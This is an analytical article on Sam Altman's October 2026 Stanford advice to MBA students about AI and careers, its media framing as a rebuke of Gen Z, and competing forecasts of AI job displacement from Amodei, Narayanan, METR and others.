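# Sam Altman's October 2026 advice to MBA students and young workers on AI and careers

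## What Altman said at Stanford

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In an interview at Stanford University's Graduate School of Business in October 2026, he complained that business students keep chasing whatever was fashionable five years earlier and said they should do something new instead. He said AI will take over much of the work people now do, and that a period of upheaval is a good time to start out.

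The complaint was about people studying for a Master of Business Administration (MBA), a graduate degree in management that usually takes two years. Most MBA students have already worked for some years, and many use the degree to move up or switch industries, so they are an odd group to represent young workers in general. Much of the worry about AI and the young is about entry-level jobs, which require little or no experience in the occupation, and MBA graduates usually aim higher.

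Altman himself took a different route. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z*, the main press report of the interview, Fore (2026) recounts that Altman dropped out of Stanford in 2005, where he was studying computer science, to co-found Loopt, a location-based social network. Another company later bought Loopt. According to the biography published with STVP's *The Possibilities of AI*, an earlier talk at Stanford, Altman was president of Y Combinator, which backs very early-stage companies, from 2014 to 2019. He co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research lab in 2015.

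Fore's article, published in the business magazine Fortune on October 28, places the interview in the week before. A short Chinese notice, Sina's *OpenAI联合创始人Sam Altman：在扩展超级智能的同时保持人性* (2026; roughly, "OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman: staying human while scaling superintelligence"), gives the date as Thursday, October 22, and credits the Stanford business school for its information. That fits Fore's dating, though it could be the day the school put the video online rather than the day of the talk.

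According to the notice, Altman discussed several topics besides careers. He explained why he first thought of OpenAI as a retirement project, why he hopes AI will bring a new renaissance and why cybersecurity risks deserve more attention. He also talked about how AI's progress affects the debate on safety and why people and their work will always matter, and he recounted how he nearly became an investment banker.

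He had told that story before, at the Internapalooza Conference in July, Osmonbekov and Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune. In his second year at college he was, in his words, "peer pressured and tricked" into accepting an internship at the bank Goldman Sachs, which he did not take up. "At the time, that was the cool thing," he said. The story clearly parallels his advice to the MBA students, since he nearly did what everybody around him wanted to do but founded a company instead, and it worked out extremely well. However, it is a single case, and people hear about it because it worked out.

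### The career remarks

In Fore's account, Altman begins by acknowledging it is "totally true" that AI will take over "huge numbers of tasks that people do today". He says it will do them "better, cheaper, and faster", and also "completely differently".

The first remark is about "tasks". A task is one piece of work, such as drafting a memo or checking one spreadsheet against another, while a job is a set of tasks that one person is responsible for. AI can take over many tasks without eliminating any jobs, so we can't infer much from the first remark alone about whether anyone will be out of work.

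Altman's next claim goes further. Fore reports him as saying that AI will entirely handle "wide swaths" of current jobs, at least as people do them today. Only the words "wide swaths" are a direct quotation. The rest is Fore's paraphrase, including the important qualifier about how people do the jobs today. If AI does everything that a financial analyst did in 2026, the analyst may be unemployed, or may have the same title and employer but spend the day on different work. Altman's claim, as Fore reports it, is compatible with both, so a student choosing a career can't tell from it which to expect.

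Exposure measures how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up, but not whether AI will replace workers. Displacement occurs when AI takes over work that people used to do.

If a consulting firm employs ten junior analysts and AI becomes able to do half of their work, the analysts are heavily exposed. Whether the firm displaces any of them depends on how it responds. It could produce the same reports with five people. It could cut its prices, sell twice as many reports and keep all ten. Or it could keep all ten because its clients insist on having a person who is accountable for errors. Altman's first remark is about exposure, while the one about "wide swaths" of jobs comes close to being about displacement.

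Altman also cautioned that the change will come more slowly than many people expect. Fore paraphrases this remark too, and gives no date or rate. For someone planning a career, it may be the most useful thing Altman said, but its value depends on the timing. A job that AI takes over in 2028 is a terrible choice for a 2027 graduate, but the same job could be a good one if it lasts until 2045, because the graduate would have time to earn, learn and move on. The remark's meaning also depends on whose expectations Altman had in mind. If someone expects most office jobs to vanish within two years and it takes six, the change is slower than they expected, but the decade is still very rough for office workers.

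One ordinary reason for delay is slow adoption. Firms and people can take years to put a technology to regular use after it becomes capable. A company may buy access to an AI model in an afternoon and then spend years working out which decisions to trust it with, who checks its work and what to do with the staff.

The October interview is easy to confuse with Altman's February 2026 appearance at Stanford, when he opened TreeHacks, an annual student-run programming contest, before more than 1,000 people. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports that he said a student then in the second year would "graduate into a world with AGI in it". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can learn and apply knowledge at least as well as a human. AGI by about 2028 is consistent with the October interview's slower change in jobs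 than many expect only if adoption trails well behind ability.

Altman then made the remark that drew headlines, describing his "chronic disappointment with MBA students", who "always want to go do the thing that was cool five years ago". He did not name an industry in that remark. He added, "I think this is a great time to go do the new thing."

The reports quote the end of the complaint differently. In Fore's version, the students chase the old thing "rather than try something new". In *Sam Altman Says Gen Z Are Lame for Not Worshipping AI*, written for the technology site Futurism, Landymore (2026) has "and not do the new thing". Both articles link to the same YouTube video, so at least one quotation is not word for word. Landymore's is probably closer to what Altman said, because it is clumsier, as speech usually is, and his article describes the reaction in the room, which suggests that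 he worked from the recording.

The difference in wording matters a little. "Something new" could be anything, including a trade nobody at business school has thought of or a company in an unglamorous part of the economy. "The new thing" sounds like one particular thing, and when the head of OpenAI uses the phrase in 2026, there is little doubt that he means AI. The first version is advice to students to stop following fashion, but the second could just as well be advice to follow the current fashion instead of the last one.

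Altman gave this advice because he thought newcomers do best in unsettled times. He said people should want to start a career "at a time of the greatest change, when the playing field is most ...", in Fore's wording; Landymore's version is "the highest degree of change". Presumably, experience and contacts are worth less when a field is changing, so newcomers have less to catch up on.

Altman was speaking only about people with "high potential, drive, ideas", a fresh perspective and new skills, who he said "tend to do relatively well when the ground is shaking the most". Stanford's business school tries to admit such people, but it is much less clear what his claim implies for a graduate of average ability with no savings. "Relatively" is also ambiguous, because a talented 25-year-old can do well compared with everyone else in a bad job market and still do worse than they would have in a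 calm one.

Altman also said students could build many businesses on the technology OpenAI has released, and that these would be "much bigger and, I hope, more important than OpenAI". He may well believe this, but a company that builds on OpenAI's technology normally pays OpenAI, so he was also recommending that some very capable people become his customers. The advice may still be right, but his recommendation is weak evidence for it. The case has to rest on what happens to people who take such advice.

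The interviewer raised a different problem when she replied that students should then go and do the new thing, "even if AI is the cool thing right now". Landymore writes that she sounded almost incredulous and that the crowd roared with laughter. Her objection is a good one, because if the mistake is to pick what everyone admires, a business student who picks AI in 2026 may be making it again and may be disappointed by 2031. Landymore adds that AI is itself close to being what was cool five years ago, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

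In Altman's defense, he may have been objecting to arriving late, not to popularity itself. The only question would then be whether AI is still early, and answering it requires evidence about how long such openings last.

### From MBA students to Gen Z

Most people who came across these remarks will have seen them presented as an attack on a generation. Fore's headline describes Altman as disappointed "in Gen Z", usually counted as people born from about 1997 to 2012. Landymore's headline says he called Gen Z "lame", which is Futurism's word. In *I think this is a great time to go do the new*, for the technology site TechRadar, Moore (2026) also tied the remark to Gen Z, presenting it as advice that those entering the workforce need to try something different "to stand out versus AI".

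Altman said "MBA students", not "Gen Z", in the quotation behind all this. The two groups overlap, since a typical MBA student in 2026 is in the late twenties and among the oldest members of Gen Z. But very few members of Gen Z are MBA students, and the youngest were still in high school. Replacing "MBA students" with "Gen Z" also changes the meaning of the complaint. Altman's wording describes people with a costly degree, several years of experience and a choice of employers, so the complaint is that they use a strong position timidly. It is just unkind when aimed at a 22-year-old who has sent out 200 applications.

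The headlines had some basis. Altman's remarks about starting a career in a time of change apply more to a first job than a second one, and he addressed them to anyone "heading into the world right now". It is fair to report that he had advice for young workers, but not that young workers as a group disappoint him.

Fore's headline also changes trying something new to "embracing AI", and Landymore's changes it to "worshipping" AI. The quoted complaint does not mention AI. The interviewer guessed that Altman meant AI, which is reasonable, but using AI at work, joining an AI company and founding a business on top of AI are different career choices. A student going into banking could still use AI at work.

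One newspaper, the Malayalam-language Indian daily Mathrubhumi (2026), kept the original target of Altman's complaint. It ran the story on its careers pages under a headline that translates roughly as "MBAs have an old mindset; don't go after the jobs of five years ago". The paper added its own description of these jobs as "traditional", but Altman was complaining about what was cool five years ago, which need not be traditional.

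The phrase "jobs apocalypse", meaning rapid mass unemployment caused by AI, also tends to appear in articles about Altman and work. It comes from coverage of his appearance by video link at a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney five months earlier, and does not occur in the career remarks quoted from Stanford. *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (Small, 2026) and *Sam Altman Says AI ‘Jobs Apocalypse’ He Once Predicted Probably Won’t Happen* (Schneid, 2026) were both published that May. Altman told the conference that he had expected far more white-collar jobs to be gone by then, and that he was "delighted to be wrong".

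## Altman's argument and how it changed

Altman's advice at Stanford is based on an argument he had made in parts over the previous months, mostly in long interviews. The full argument is more persuasive than the complaint about MBA students.

Altman's argument starts from tasks, and he doesn't treat any as permanently beyond AI. In August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra that AI will eventually do everything people do, perhaps better, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼最新采访：AI还没有到iPhone时刻，不缺技术缺交互* (2026), a Chinese digest of the interview whose title roughly means that AI has not reached its iPhone moment. On this view, if jobs survive, it will be for some reason other than AI's inability to do them.

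Altman thinks they survive because people want human contact and someone to hold responsible. He had AI answer his email and his messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, signing itself as "Sam's AI", but then went back to answering some of them himself. He concluded that "we really do care about people", according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *OpenAI’s Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (2026). 凤凰网's *奥特曼承认：高估了AI抢饭碗！黄仁勋：失业论完全搞反了* (2026), whose headline describes Altman as admitting that he overestimated AI's threat to jobs, reports a remark he made in July on the investing podcast Invest Like the Best. He said people don't really want an AI chief executive, because they want to know who makes a company's decisions and who answers for them. If he is right, an accountant may keep her clients long after AI can do the accounts, since they pay partly for a person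 to sign the accounts and take responsibility for them.

Altman told Senra that habit also slows change, because companies keep buying from the same suppliers and people keep working in the same way, even when something better is available. His example was Blockbuster, the video rental chain, whose customers kept driving to its shops even though Netflix would already post them DVDs. According to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview, he said that he too still clicks through email and copies and pastes as he has for 20 years, although he has Codex, OpenAI's agent for such work.

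Meanwhile, AI weakens established companies. Altman told a Stanford class that a founder can now buy, for an affordable sum, work that used to take 100 excellent engineers, 李 reports in *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则，而智能将成为人类社会的下一代公用事业*. The work is billed in tokens, the small chunks of text AI companies use to measure usage. A new company doesn't have to reorganize 100 engineers, their managers and years of software, as an old one does. Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian similarly says in Fore's article that founders who build with AI from the first day don't have to fit it into an older business. The law firm Fredrikson reports much the same reasoning from Y Combinator's 2026 Startup School, where several speakers said there had never been a better time to start a company.

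So newcomers with new skills gain most. Altman also clarified for the class what he meant by a new thing. He declined to suggest a problem to work on, because any startup idea obvious to him would be obvious to many others. He supposed that automated coding had just made possible something that perhaps four companies are working on and that will soon be a market worth trillions of dollars, but he didn't know what it was. This would have been a good answer to the interviewer who pointed out in October that AI is the cool thing now, but it doesn't much help a student who has to pick something by June.

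The steps in Altman's argument are also in tension, because the habits that protect jobs also protect old companies. Blockbuster's customers were slow to leave, and a startup waiting for such customers to switch usually has less money to survive on than the established company. Altman could reply that startups should sell to people who previously bought nothing. That is sensible, but it leaves them a much smaller opportunity.

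Responsibility is also an odd basis for advice to young people, because if trust is the part of work that stays human, people with a track record should do best. TechSpot's *Sam Altman says four years is too long for college* quotes Altman telling a roomful of interns about selling to a "big, stodgy, old company". He recalled failing to get taken seriously and deciding, "I'm just going to hire a 50-year-old". A 25-year-old probably has the best chance where buyers can judge the product without trusting the seller.

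### How his view of jobs moved

When OpenAI released its model GPT-4 in 2023, Altman expected it to upend the software industry quickly. He told Senra he had been wrong about the speed.

In 2025 Altman publicly expressed both alarm and optimism about AI and jobs. That January he said on a podcast that the whole economy would transform eventually but that "we always find new jobs", Fortune (2025) reported. In July he said, "No one knows what happens next", and predicted that some classes of jobs would vanish and others emerge (Fortune, 2025). By August he was saying that some classes of jobs "will totally go away". He added that if he were graduating then, he would feel like "the luckiest kid in all of history", as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the ‘luckiest’ kids in history*. In October he said he would be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first large company with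 an AI chief executive, an idea he dropped nine months later.

Altman broke most clearly with his earlier view in May 2026, when he told the Sydney conference that a jobs apocalypse was unlikely. He said he and his colleagues had been "roughly right" about the technology since 2022 but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects, including the effect on entry-level office jobs. But he said the risk had been real and worth discussing, and that "it still may" be. Claims Journal notes that he cited no job numbers, and that companies including HSBC, Amazon and the conference's host had announced that AI was replacing some of their jobs. He may well be right to have changed his mind, but the reasons he gave were his impression of the labor market and an experiment with his own inbox.

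Altman's own remarks give another reason to treat his inbox as weak evidence. He told Senra that people readily believe AI will overtake everyone else's work but make an exception for whatever they are doing at the moment, which he called a flaw in human psychology. He may be making the same exception, since his best example of work that AI won't take over is his own correspondence.

By August he was calling economic inertia a good thing, because it makes the transition smoother. Altman had changed his mind about both the speed of the transition and how it would happen. In early 2025 he expected new jobs to replace old ones, but by 2026 he thought many of the old jobs would stay and the work in them would change. He says that a year earlier everyone thought software engineers were finished, and that they now type hardly any code but still have a job anyone would recognize as software engineering.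 On his earlier view, it is risky for students to train for any existing office job, while on his later view they can still become engineers or accountants, as long as they expect the daily work to be different.

His advice to young people barely changed. In June 2025 he was already calling it the best time in the history of technology to start a company, according to The Singju Post's transcript of a Y Combinator event. Two months later he called it "the most exciting time to be starting out one’s career, maybe ever", as Fortune (2025) reported. So he gave the same encouragement when he expected whole classes of jobs to vanish as when he expected jobs mostly to last. That encouragement could be reasonable for founders, because cheap engineering helps them either way. It makes much less sense for people who want to be employees, since their prospects depend heavily on which forecast is right.

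Altman's talk to interns at the Internapalooza conference made headlines in August. He said that four years of college is too long and that his own two were "the exact right amount of time". He also discussed the Goldman Sachs internship he had turned down. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says Turning Down Goldman Sachs Internship Was A Difficult Call* reports that he thinks such an offer is much easier to refuse now, because a student with AI tools can build a startup largely alone and start without anyone's approval.

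Refusing an offer is easier if the alternative has improved, as it probably has for a good programmer. But refusing is also riskier when offers are scarce, and TechSpot reports that tech internships have fallen 30% since 2023. Altman acknowledged the limits of his own case, saying of leaving college, "You don't get to run the experiment twice."

### From tasks to jobs, with numbers

Human contact and responsibility explain why people keep doing some work, but not how many will have jobs doing it. That depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls, which economists call the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 1% price cut raises the quantity sold by about 0.5%, and if it is 2, by about 2%. Tax returns have a low elasticity because people don't file more of them when the price falls. Custom software may have a high one because many small firms want programs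 that nobody would write for them at the old price.

Suppose AI does 40% of an occupation's hours at negligible cost. Each audit, program or report then takes 0.6 of the human hours it used to. If prices fall in proportion, the new price is also 0.6 of the old one, and with a constant elasticity *e* customers buy 0.6^(−*e*) times as much. Employment is the hours per unit multiplied by the number of units:

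0.6 × 0.6^(−*e*) = 0.6^(1−*e*)

| Elasticity (*e*) | Output, compared with before | Employment, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 129% | 77% |
| 1 | 167% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 215% | 129% |

AI that does 40% of the work cuts employment by almost a quarter in one occupation and raises it by more than a quarter in another, depending on whether the elasticity of demand is below or above 1. Altman expects it to be above 1 for software. At an OpenAI event for developers, someone asked whether cheap code would kill engineering jobs, and he replied that far more people would be creating far more value, according to Stellar Moments. Economists call this possibility the Jevons paradox, after the Victorian economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal.

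Several of the assumptions favor Altman's argument. Prices fall by the full 40% only if wages are the only cost and competition makes firms pass on all of the saving. If wages are half the cost, or firms keep half the saving, prices fall by 20%. Employment at an elasticity of 1.5 then drops to 84% of its old level instead of rising to 129%. If firms keep all of the saving, employment drops to 60% at any elasticity. Similarly, according to the article in 凤凰网, jobs shrink if the market can't grow or if the boss uses the gain to lay people off.

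Elasticity also doesn't stay constant, because customers eventually have enough. If AI's share of the hours rises to 80% and elasticity stays at 1.5, the formula implies that customers buy 11 times as much and employment more than doubles, which is implausible. If AI does all the work, no jobs remain however much people buy. The formula can also underestimate how much people buy, because AI may improve the product as well as lower its price.

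For someone starting out, the most worrying assumption is that all hours of work are alike. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers, of whom 40 are juniors doing only the tasks that AI takes over and 60 are seniors doing the rest. At an elasticity of 1, output rises by two thirds, so employers want 100 seniors and no juniors. Total employment is unchanged, but there are no entry-level jobs. Real firms are less extreme, because juniors do some of the other work and firms need people who can become seniors later. Still, a forecast that an occupation will keep its size is very little help in predicting whether it will hire graduates.

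### Huang's radiologists and engineers

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips much of the AI industry depends on, argued at Startup School in July 2026 that fear of AI destroying jobs is "exactly backwards". In *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks, not jobs*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports his reasoning that a job's purpose involves many tasks and remains after AI has taken some of them. For example, he argues that hospitals have long backlogs of patients, so when scans take less time to read, they admit more patients and hire more nurses and radiologists. This is a claim about elasticity, since a backlog is unmet demand. Huang conceded that some occupations will disappear completely.

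He said software engineering jobs grew by 10% in a year and radiology jobs by roughly 20%, according to The AI Corner's *Jensen Huang Bet Wrong, Told the Truth*. 凤凰网 reports that the radiology growth took place over the past few years.

Huang's radiology figure looks too high. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a study in the Journal of the American College of Radiology that found about 12% more practicing radiologists in 2022 than in 2010. That is a little under 1% a year, so 20% growth would take almost two decades. A second study in the same journal projects growth of 26% to 40% by 2055, which is also slow. Radiologists take many years to train, so a sudden jump in their number would be surprising. Huang may have been thinking of vacancies, or of growth after 2022.

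He is right about the direction, which was the more important part. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. He has since said that he spoke too broadly, and hospitals that took his advice would now be short of staff. But most of the measured growth came before AI was reading many scans, and an aging population needs more scans anyway. The numbers are evidence that radiology survived the early years of AI, but not that AI created the jobs.

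The software figure is harder to assess, because 凤凰网 repeats it without a source. Testing it would require knowing the country, the years and who counts as a software engineer. A 10% rise could also be a rebound from layoffs. Even if the figure is correct, Huang has picked two occupations with unusually high unmet demand. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts these with a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI was removing a net 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects most, such as marketing, graphic design and customer service. Huang's examples and the Goldman Sachs estimate can both be true, because a company with a backlog of software projects can use more engineers but probably doesn't have a backlog of complaints that it wants to hire people to answer.

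### What Altman has to gain

The obvious objection to Altman's advice is that he is recruiting customers. 龙 reports in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* that Altman said in July that OpenAI doesn't want to swallow every startup and really wants to be the platform and sell AI. OpenAI sells tokens, and TechSpot quotes him telling the interns that one person can now build a startup "with a lot of AI tokens, but not much else".

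Altman has no equity in OpenAI, which Invest Like the Best covered in a segment of its July interview, but he runs a company that has committed to enormous spending on computing and needs customers to pay for it. His softer line on jobs also came at a convenient time. When he told the Sydney audience in May not to expect an apocalypse, OpenAI was preparing to file for a public share offering at a valuation that could reach $1 trillion. Predicting mass unemployment would not have helped the offering. By October, a headline on Fortune's *Sam Altman* page described it as delayed.

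Altman's advice could be right even if he stands to gain from it. He was teaching Stanford students how to start a startup in 2014, before OpenAI existed, so he didn't invent the advice to sell tokens. But he was running Y Combinator at the time, which also benefits when talented people found companies.

People in the industry accuse the pessimists of having motives too. Hong (2026) reports that Huang said AI leaders who warn of doom "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". Huang calls this "the single greatest time to start a company", and according to Fortune (2026) his own company is worth roughly $4.7 trillion as demand for its AI chips has soared. If self-interest can explain the warnings and the reassurance equally well, it is no reason to believe one over the other.

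The May statement on jobs came without data, and the argument about startups leaves out the people who failed. In September Altman told Axios (2026) that anyone who wants a company now has "genius-level employees in every area of expertise", and described a man who had used AI to write a program and sold it to 50 people for about $500 a month. If each of them pays that, he takes in about $25,000 a month, a very good living if it lasts. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* (2026) observes that he kept his examples deliberately small, which makes them more believable. But the example of one happy OpenAI customer doesn't show how many others wrote a program and sold it to nobody, or what they spent on tokens first.

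A founder should also check what happens if the supplier raises its prices or launches the same product itself. Altman told Senra that OpenAI shouldn't try to compete with all its customers. He may mean it, but a founder would be safer with software that can switch to another company's model.

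## The rival forecasts of how fast jobs will go

Altman's advice assumes that jobs will change slowly enough for people to adapt. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks much office work may disappear too quickly for that. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, thinks AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, and that people should use the time to build skills. A student's plans should depend heavily on which forecast they believe.

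### Amodei's warning

Amodei used to be OpenAI's vice president of research. His company, Anthropic, makes the Claude models and now competes with OpenAI. In May 2025 he said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He was referring to jobs in fields such as technology, finance, law and consulting, which many MBA graduates enter.

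Even the low end of Amodei's range would match the peak of about 10% that US unemployment reached after the 2008 financial crisis. Reaching the high end, 20%, would take heavy losses among experienced or manual workers as well as entry-level office workers. If half of all entry-level white-collar workers lost their jobs and none found another, unemployment would rise from its June 2026 level of 4.2% to 20% only if such workers made up nearly a third of the labor force, which seems far too many.

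In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei begins his argument with farming. Machines first made farmers faster and then took over parts of the work. Even when machines did 90% of it, a farmer could do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, so wages kept rising. Farm jobs collapsed only when machines did nearly everything, and people moved to factories and later to offices. Amodei accepts that technology normally works this way, but says he would bet "pretty strongly" against AI doing the same.

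His simplest reason is that AI is improving faster than people can retrain. In two years, he writes, AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing all or almost all of the code for some engineers. He concedes that speed alone would only make the transition more painful, but he gives other reasons to expect lasting damage. One is that AI affects many occupations at once. A junior banker displaced by ordinary software could move to consulting or law, which need similar general abilities, but AI affects all three and may also be good at whatever new jobs appear. He also thinks AI is overtaking less able people first. If so, it threatens the weaker workers in every office occupation, and retraining won't help them much.

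Amodei's last reason, that AI companies quickly fix their models' weaknesses, is the most damaging to Altman's case. The companies measure what their models do badly, collect examples and train the next model on them, which Amodei says often removes a weakness within months. The farmer's remaining 10% of the work protects the farmer's job only until machines can do it too. In the elasticity example, customers bought more of the work as it got cheaper, but employment could grow only because people still did part of each unit. If that part keeps shrinking toward zero, demand eventually can't grow fast enough to offset the loss.

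Altman relies on people wanting human contact, and Amodei is less sure that they will. He points out that many people already find it easier to discuss personal problems with AI than with a therapist. His sister, who had medical problems during a pregnancy, found that Claude had a better bedside manner than her care providers. Altman drew the opposite conclusion from his own inbox, but neither anecdote helps much to predict what millions of customers will pay for.

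Economists have a more general reply, comparative advantage, which holds that even someone who is worse at everything can gain by specializing in whatever they are least bad at. Amodei answers that small transaction costs could cancel the gain, and that wages could be very low even if people still had something to offer. He has a point, because if AI can do an hour of a junior's work for ten cents, an employer has no reason to pay the junior more than that for it. Comparative advantage implies that the junior can still do something useful, but not that the work will pay enough to live on.

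### How the warning has changed

In May 2026 Amodei used the farming argument to reassure people. He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10% and becomes about ten times as productive. In a Fortune article on why AI had not yet destroyed many office jobs, Lichtenberg (2026) treats this as Amodei softening his position for about a month. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that there was "a decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" despite everyone's efforts, and that this might be intrinsic to the technology.

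In late November, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) still associated Amodei with the five-year warning, but described it as a warning that AI could replace "some" entry-level white-collar jobs, which is far weaker than half. The starting date also matters, because five years from the original interview ends in May 2030, while five years from Puri's article ends in November 2031. The earlier date is the right one for checking Amodei's forecast.

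By then Amodei was also arguing for slower AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Even a few such waits would push back a five-year forecast by only about a year.

His company's official position is more cautious. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which accompanied his June essay, proposes government responses to three levels of unemployment (roughly 5%, 10% and unprecedented) and says that the pace of AI's progress and spread is uncertain. In September, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) covered these three levels under a headline that gave four years for those losses. Losing one in five of all white-collar jobs could mean more losses than losing half of the entry-level ones. If a quarter of white-collar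 jobs are entry-level, half of those is one white-collar job in eight.

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market so far. Lichtenberg reports that he also didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. McCrory's assessment is consistent with Amodei's view in January that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. But if McCrory is right about the year to July 2027, the whole rise in unemployment to 10% or more would have to happen in the following three years to meet Amodei's original deadline.

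### How fast the models are improving

People who expect AI to displace workers quickly often cite METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon can do about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

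The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold each year.

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or a little over six doublings from 27 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it reaches a working year in about 22 months, in the fall of 2028. Students who started a two-year MBA in the fall of 2026 will have graduated a few months earlier. The date depends heavily on the doubling rate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that rate the date would be early 2030,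 still just inside Amodei's original window.

But a year-long horizon on these tasks would not mean that AI could do a year of anyone's job. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software, and a 50% success rate is much more useful when someone can check the answer. Five independent attempts have about a 97% chance of producing at least one success, and a programmer can run a test to find it. A manager choosing between five strategies for entering the Brazilian market has no such test. And a project that needs five steps in a row, each with a 50% chance of success, works only 3% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but the difference is still large.

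The same METR report included tasks that require more judgment. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* similarly finds that the recent acceleration is mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people who treat the software results as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the office workforce. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. Managers and lawyers probably have longer than programmers before AI can replace them, but they would be unwise to assume that it will remain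 unable to do work that requires judgment.

Amodei's side can also point to the record of forecasts. Benjamin Todd, a writer who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in prediction contests, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

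Cotra's record was more mixed. In January 2026 she expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, though the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her January forecast, but the tasks had changed, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

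Todd's results are a good reason to distrust anyone who says AI won't be able to do something for decades, but they are much weaker support for Amodei's forecast about jobs. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic about progress, and Amodei is one of them. The test scores measure ability and the revenue measures sales, so neither measures job losses. Revenue of $100 billion is enormous for two young companies, but American employers spend well over $10 trillion a year on pay and benefits. Altman's own forecasts show that someone can be right about the technology and wrong about jobs.

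### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan set out his view in a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defends "AI as normal technology", a framework he developed with the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. The name is a little misleading, because Narayanan says AI is as transformative as the industrial revolution and that future jobs will be radically different. By "normal" he means that AI capabilities affect the economy through the same slow steps as earlier inventions.

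He uses electricity as an example. Somebody has to discover the principles and turn them into useful products, and then people and firms have to change how they live and work, which can take longest. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electricity didn't drive most factory machinery until about 40 years later, partly because owners had to redesign their factories to get much benefit from it. A hospital that buys an AI model in 2026 has to reorganize in a similar way.

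Narayanan says his framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. He takes the possibility seriously but doesn't worry much about it. Even if it happened, he argues, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

The exception looked more relevant four months later, when METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, summarizes METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the increase. He says a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates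 could be wrong or some bottleneck could appear. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Doubling the speed of research is not yet a discontinuity, but it makes Narayanan's argument harder to defend. He bases his confidence about jobs on how past technologies spread, and he says himself that this history may stop being a guide once AI improves itself. His best reply is that courts, hospitals and cautious customers don't move faster just because a laboratory does. That is true, but it only protects jobs in organizations that can survive being slow to change.

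### Where the forecasts part

All three men agree that adoption lags behind what AI can do. They disagree about whether it will still lag once AI agents, which carry out long pieces of work on their own, can do a whole job. Most of today's delay comes from fitting AI into work that people also do, because firms have to split up tasks, train staff and check results. An agent that could do everything a junior accountant does would need much less of this, since the firm could treat it roughly like a new hire.

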